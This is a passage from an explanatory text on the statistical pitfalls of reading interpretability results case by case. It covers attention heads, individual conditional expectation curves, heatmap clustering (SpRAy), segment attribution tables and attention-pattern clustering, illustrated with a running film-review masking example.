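She can report that the head gives the negation word a mean weight of 0.50, and that masking the word changed the label in 58% of the reviews where it had the largest weight (70 of 120) and in 25% of the others (20 of 80). The difference is 33 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 46, so the map carries some information about which reviews depend on the word.

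In about 60% of reviews from the same source, the head's largest weight is on the negation word. Masking the word changes the label in about 45% of reviews, and both are true in 35%. The instance claim is therefore false for most reviews, although the averaged map is correct.

What she may say about a given review depends on what she has measured there. If she has only seen that the head's largest weight is on the negation word, she can put the chance that masking will change the label at 58%. If she also knows the length of the review, the chance may be very different. Suppose the 120 reviews divide like this:

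| Reviews with the largest weight on the negation word | Label changes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 70 | 86% |
| Long | 10 | 50 | 20% |

For a long review, using both the averaged map and the review's own map would still mislead her four times out of five. Once she has masked the word in that review and seen whether the label changes, she no longer needs these percentages.

The map helps only modestly to predict the result of masking. If she predicts a change whenever the largest weight is on the negation word, and no change otherwise, she is right for 130 of the 200 reviews, or 65%. If she always predicted no change, she would be right for 110, or 55%.

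### When every case passes

Suppose another head passes the whole test in 100 random reviews out of 100. This doesn't show that it never fails. If its true failure rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, the highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with *n* successes, at 95% confidence, is given by

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

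This is the rule of three. A failure rate of 3% would mean 300 wrong explanations in 10,000 reviews. To bring the limit below 1%, the researcher would need about 300 random reviews without a failure. The rule does not apply to examples picked because they look clear, or once the kind of review changes, for instance from film reviews to restaurant reviews.

### Individual curves beside the mean

Several methods keep more detail than a single average without requiring someone to read every case. The simplest draws one curve per case. It comes from work on ordinary prediction models, where researchers often plot how the average prediction changes as they vary one input *x*:

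$$\bar f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x,c_i)$$

Here *c* stands for all the other inputs of case *i*, which stay fixed. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed plotting the *N* curves separately, with the mean drawn on top. They called these individual conditional expectation curves.

In one simulation with 1,000 cases, the outcome rose with the input in about half the cases and fell equally steeply in the rest, depending on a third variable. The mean curve was nearly flat, as if the input didn't matter, but the individual curves showed both slopes.

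They also modelled a trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. Switching the treatment in the model barely changed the average predicted depression score, but it changed individual patients' predictions by between −3 and +3 points, a range almost 20% as wide as the spread in the observed scores. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine. These are predictions for treatments the patients did not receive, so the curves describe the model and don't establish what would have happened to a patient.

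Some differences between curves can be artefacts. Goldstein and colleagues marked each case's actual value on its curve, so that readers can see where the curves extend beyond the data. In a model of wine ratings, the predicted score for many low-alcohol wines fell as the pH rose and then began to climb. The data had no low-alcohol wines in the range where the score climbed, so that part of the curve was an extrapolation.

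One way to check whether differences between curves could be noise is to hide the real plot among 19 plots from simulated data in which the input has the same effect in every case. A viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot by luck. When this check was tried on two real plots, the one from depression data was easy to pick out, but the one from wine data was easy to confuse with a simulated plot.

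The researcher with the film reviews can do the same for each review by setting the head's weight on the negation word to a series of values from 0 to 1, rescaling the other weights and plotting the probability of "positive". The curve should fall for a review that says "not good" and rise for one that says "not bad". These opposite slopes could cancel out, making the mean curve flat even if the head mattered in every review.

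Each curve still varies only one input, so it can be flat when a second phrase in the review is enough for the label.

### Clusters of heatmaps

In step 4, the researcher chose to compare short and long reviews. Clustering can also find groups that nobody thought of. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows why this is needed, using photographs of ships. The average heatmap for ships is brightest in the centre of the image, but the heatmaps for single photographs highlight the wheelhouse in some cases and the sails or bow in others.

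Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), groups similar heatmaps in four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and cluster the resulting network.
4. Estimate the number of clusters from the network's eigenvalues.

The last step uses the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*. *W* has a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and the diagonal of *D* lists how many links each map has. *L* has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group. For example, if four maps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Groups in real data are rarely completely separate, so the researcher looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

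Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an older type of image classifier and found four groups of horse photographs. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and, in the remaining two, a small source tag that appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset. Neither clustering the photographs themselves nor clustering a deep network's heatmaps for the same class produced separate groups. The groups therefore came from how the older classifier processed the images, not just from how the images looked.

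The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". These edits are direct evidence only for the edited images, so the evidence for the other photographs in the same groups is still indirect.

Using SpRAy, the researchers also found that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the plain borders that the software added to make each image square. Nobody who inspected the network's heatmaps by hand had noticed this. When the researchers filled the borders in other ways, such as with random noise, the aeroplane score fell.

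But you can't always judge from whether two heatmaps look alike whether the classifier used the same strategy for both. For example, it relies on the source tag in both groups of tagged photographs, but the tag falls in a different place on the map because one group contains upright photographs and the other contains wide ones.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on datasets whose groups they already knew. Most datasets had 1,000 images, including one or two groups of 10 that lacked the usual link between a shortcut and the label. SpRAy recovered the groups almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. When the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have contained 10, and only 6 of the 30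 belonged there. When the shortcut was a person's gender, Delzer and Bender obtained no usable groups.

Instead, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour. In a set of tissue images, it picked out a few with a black bar across them. The model may have used these features, since both seemed to correlate with the labels by chance, but Delzer and Bender did not test whether it did. They also needed extensive tuning to find acceptable groups in some datasets, and doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found them.

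### Averages over named parts of an image

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) avoid the problem of position by averaging over named parts, so a watermark counts as the same part whichever corner it is in. A segmentation model finds parts such as "eyes" or "watermark" in each image. Their segment attribution table then lists the average saliency of each part and ranks the parts within the image.

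They tested this on networks that distinguish zebras from horses, after adding watermarks to some of the zebra photographs used for training. The tables ranked 12 parts, with 1 as the most important:

| Training zebras with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.74 |
| 15% | 4.98 |
| 25% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.92 |

At 25%, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points, so the shortcut was visible in the tables before it was clear from accuracy. However, Hinns and Martens computed these ranks on test images to which they had added watermarks, so the watermark was common in those images even though it was rare in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method finds a feature that is rare in the inspected images.

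When a feature is detected in only some images, its average rank depends on how the researcher combines the tables. In 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, the segmentation model found teeth in 26. The average rank of teeth was 2.65 across those 26 photographs, but 7.78 across all 100 when undetected parts were ranked last. Hinns and Martens warn that the second method can hide rare cases, and they report both figures. Counting a missing token as zero dilutes a corpus average in the same way.

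The tables also lose detail inside each part, because positive and negative saliency within it can cancel. They omit any feature that the segmentation model has no label for.

### Attention maps by the million

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) clusters whole attention maps instead of averaging them. The researchers ran three StarCoder2 models, which write code, on Java files cut to 256 tokens. They used an image model, trained to fill in hidden parts of attention maps, to convert each map into 512 numbers, and then clustered each head's maps separately. There were about 110,000 maps per head and up to 1,920 heads per model.

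Many heads produced only a few kinds of map, but others produced a wide variety, especially in the later layers of the middle-sized model. If a head's maps vary widely, their average may resemble none of the common kinds. Random tokens produced few recognisable patterns, which suggests that many patterns depend on meaningful input.

A separate program then used the clusters from all the heads to predict whether the model's output was correct. Its predictions were right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. Half the outputs were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The patterns therefore carry some information about single cases, but even on the best task, about three predictions in ten were wrong.

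Katzy and colleagues also switched off the heads that mattered most to this prediction and, as a control, the same number of random heads. In the best case, switching off a few of the selected heads produced 271 more correct answers out of 2,000. When they switched off too many, the model no longer gave any correct answers, whereas switching off random heads reduced performance gradually.

The gain of 271 is a net figure from 2,000 answers, half of which were wrong to begin with. Suppose that switching off the heads corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of correct ones. With 1,000 of each, the net gain is 270. But if the model is normally right 95% of the time, the same change corrects 15 answers in every 1,000 and spoils about 28. Whether to switch off the heads for a particular input depends on that input and can't be determined from the net gain.

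The clusters also contain less detail than the individual maps. One cluster can contain maps with the same diagonal lines in different places, so a researcher can't tell from a map's cluster which word the head attended to. Maps with similar square patterns at different scales ended up in separate clusters. Katzy and colleagues say that their method finds patterns worth investigating but does not explain the mechanism behind them.

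### What case-by-case checks cost

Testing many heads produces many false discoveries. A researcher who tests 144 heads against 10 types of word makes 1,440 comparisons. If no head has a real preference, about 72 of these will still pass a test at the 5% significance level by chance. To reduce false discoveries, she can use a much stricter threshold, or choose promising heads using one half of the reviews and test only those on the other half.

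Single-case results also depend on the details of the intervention. If three of five reasonable replacements for the negation word change the label, the researcher should call that review undecided instead of reporting the result of whichever replacement she tried first.

Explanation methods can also go wrong on single cases. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show that LIME and a method based on Shapley values can assign importance to an input that neither affects the output nor correlates with anything that does. They propose dividing the inputs into regions where similar features matter and measuring importance within each region. This makes the explanations more stable, but each explanation then describes a region rather than a single case, so a researcher again has to check whether it holds for the case in question.

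Smaller groups describe their members better but make the averages noisier. As *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) sets out for explanations of toxic-language classifiers, the variance of a group's mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar m_g)=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

where *n* is the number of cases in the group. The largest gap between groups is therefore especially sensitive to small ones. If the researcher split her 200 reviews into 20 groups of 10, and masking had the same 45% chance of changing the label in all of them, the highest and lowest groups would still typically differ by nearly 60 percentage points.

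A single run can produce clusters by chance. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) checks for this in a model of cars' fuel consumption. It refits the model's local explanations 100 times on slightly altered data, clusters the 157 test cars each time and counts how often each pair of cars falls into the same group. The final groups contain cars that were usually clustered together.

A stable cluster can still reflect how the inputs are worded rather than how the model processes them. This sometimes happened when researchers grouped prompts by their circuit scores. Suppose one cluster contains reviews with "isn't" and another contains reviews with "is not". The researcher can rewrite each review in the other form and repeat the masking test. If a review moves to the other cluster but masking has the same effect as before, the clusters probably separate two spellings rather than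 two mechanisms.
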